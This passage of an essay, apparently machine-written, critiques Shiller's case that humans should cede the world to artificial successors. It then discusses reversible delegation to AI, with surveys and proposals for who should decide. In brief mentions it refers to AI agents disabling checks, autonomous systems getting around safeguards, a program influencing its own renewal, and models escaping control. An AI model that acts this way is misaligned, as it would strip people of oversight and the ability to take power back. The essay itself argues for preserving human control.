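3. When people can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would support much better lives if they went to artificial beings.
5. People should therefore let the human species die out and leave its resources to artificial successors.

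Under Shiller's plan, people would have fewer children, or none, and the last people would have artificial beings for company. He doesn't propose killing anyone or forcing anyone to accept the plan. He leaves open whether following it is a duty or merely "the good and decent thing".

Shiller defends the third premise by comparing it with a principle most people accept, that it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small benefit today. The people who suffered from the ruined climate would not have been born under a different policy, so the choice wouldn't make them worse off. It must therefore be wrong because it leads to a worse future. If so, he argues, there is an equally good reason to choose the better one.

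He responds to three objections. Struggle and imperfection may make life meaningful, but he argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans had exactly the right amount of misery, and that designers could give artificial beings whatever struggles were good for them. Medicine might remove human failings, but starting from scratch is probably easier, and human bodies would still use a lot of land and food. People add to the world's diversity, but artificial beings could be more varied, and small human communities could remain.

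The first premise is difficult because nobody knows how to tell whether an artificial mind is conscious. PPC Land's *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical demands AI be disarmed from power and war* reports the Pope's view that today's systems feel neither joy nor pain and have no conscience. Shiller accepts that doubt about artificial consciousness is very reasonable, but says it does not affect the moral question. That is true, but the doubt matters a great deal to anyone who has to act. If the successors felt nothing, the plan would irreversibly leave a world with nobody in it to benefit.

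Evidence since 2017 counts against the second premise. Shiller assumed that designers would choose their creations' traits, but developers now train or evolve AI systems and discover their traits afterwards. The agents that disabled a check or lost their caution show how easily unwanted traits arise.

Even if every premise were true, the conclusion would go too far. If humans kept 1% of the resources, artificial beings would still have 99%, so the better future would lose very little. Shiller himself allows "token" human communities. The argument would also apply to the successors as soon as somebody designed an even better mind. With self-improving programs, that might happen every few months, so no generation would have a secure claim to exist.

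Danaher's milder view avoids these problems. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, he argues that such beings could make human lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after people die. This doesn't require humans to disappear. Shiller does want people to give way, but he would leave that choice to them, and his argument doesn't give any program the right to make it for them.

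### Delegation that people can take back

Many people would accept a compromise in which AI makes decisions as long as people can take the power back. This is consistent with Estlund's argument in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that bosses can be legitimate, but that knowing best isn't enough to make them so. Perhaps voters can authorize a program the way patients authorize a surgeon.

A formal right to take back power may be of little use if exercising it is expensive. Suppose a city saves $1 million a year by letting a program run its buses, and returning to human planners would cost $50 million, or $5 million a year spread over ten years. The city then has a financial reason to tolerate up to $6 million of harm a year before it takes the buses back. If the planners have retired and the cost of returning has risen to $200 million, that limit rises to $21 million, even though the city's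 legal right hasn't changed.

Whether people can still take power back also depends on which kind of understanding they have lost. If engineers can't explain a circuit but can test it, they can replace it when it fails. When people can't check a program, they keep the right to take back control but don't know when to use it. A yearly expiry date on the program's powers would help a little, because they would lapse unless people renewed them. But voters who can't judge the program's work would have to guess whether to renew them.

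A program that people can't direct is worse still, because it would choose its own goals and might influence the renewal too. Bess expects any truly autonomous system to get around its safeguards, and OpenAI worries that people could be unable to control even an aligned one.

The imagined perfect program would hand back power whenever people asked, so a program that refused would not be perfect. The case is harder if the program would obey but warned, truthfully, that people would die if it stepped down. People might leave it in power every time. They would still have the right to decide, but they might never feel able to use it, and their own skills would decline.

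Danaher points out that human review is very hard to add once opaque systems have taken over a field. People therefore need to plan how to take power back before they delegate it, and then practise doing so. An AI company could switch off its research agents for a week every few months and have the staff continue the work. If the staff couldn't explain the current experiments or choose the next ones, the company would know that it could no longer reverse the delegation in practice.

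At least some teams would probably still pass. *Atria Dawn* describes researchers ruling out unpromising ideas before any results came in, and reports that this judgement is hard for AI to learn. Letting AI run the experiments while people still choose among them is much easier to reverse than letting AI make the choice.

### Which people would decide

"People" can mean a few executives, the governments of one or two countries, or everyone the decision affects. At present it mostly means the executives. OpenAI writes that how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence is a question "society must answer", and that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control. But OpenAI itself would judge whether it was about to surrender that control. Anthropic also wants people outside AI companies to take part in the deliberation, according to an article in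 Stuff by two University of Galway computer scientists. The two scientists go further and call for a right to inspect AI companies, because even an unreleased model could escape human control.

Pope Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which the Vatican published in May 2026, is among the most prominent statements that the decision belongs to everyone. According to Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026), he wants to "disarm" AI by freeing it from military and economic interests, regulate AI companies more strictly, and have individuals and communities help shape the technology. Lopez, in *Magnifica Humanitas Encyclical on Human Intelligence*, quotes his demand that human intelligence, "with its conscience and freedom", always guide innovation and determine its limits. So the pope values human decision-making partly because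 it involves conscience, which he thinks a machine lacks however good its choices are. People who don't share his view of conscience could still accept his call for wider participation.

Surveys give some idea of what the American public would say. YouGov (2026) asked how much people trust AI to do various things. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done enough to regulate AI, and Pew Research Center (2026) asked how important it was for the United States to lead the world in developing AI.

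| Survey | Sample | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 1,099 US adult citizens, 31 March–2 April 2026 | Trust in AI to "make ethical decisions" | 23% a great deal or a fair amount, 64% not much or not at all |
| YouGov | The same | Trust in AI to "provide accurate information" | 47% a great deal or a fair amount, 45% not much or not at all |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 US adult citizens, 17 February–20 March 2026 | Government regulation of AI | 65% say "too little" |
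| Pew Research Center | US adults, 22–28 June 2026 | US leadership in AI | 43% extremely or very important, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |

Twice as many people trust AI to inform them as trust it to make ethical decisions. This fits Estlund's distinction between knowing and ruling, but it doesn't prove that people hold his view, because they may just think AI is bad at ethics. A pollster could test this by telling half the sample to assume that an AI system had made better decisions than officials for ten years, and then asking everyone who should decide. A large difference between the two halves would mean that most people care mainly about results, while a small one would mean that they object to machines having authority.

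The public also wants things that can conflict. In a 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions, nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Yet in Pew's survey, more than three-quarters thought it at least somewhat important for their country to lead. A government could promise both, but it would have to choose between them when they conflicted.

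An elected government has a better claim to make that choice than a company, because its citizens can vote it out. But Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, and a failure of control could harm everyone. A worldwide vote is hard to imagine, but a more practical version of Estlund's jury would be an assembly of, say, 1,000 people chosen at random from all countries, about 40 of them American. They would hear evidence for several months and then recommend how far AI should be allowed to exceed people.

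Such an assembly would depend on experts to explain the issues, so it could become the kind of expert rule that Danaher warns about. No government would have to obey it, and it couldn't include people not yet born. Future people can have a say only if they are able to reverse the assembly's decisions, which would be possible after a pause or a temporary licence but perhaps not after a handover to a program that nobody could replace.
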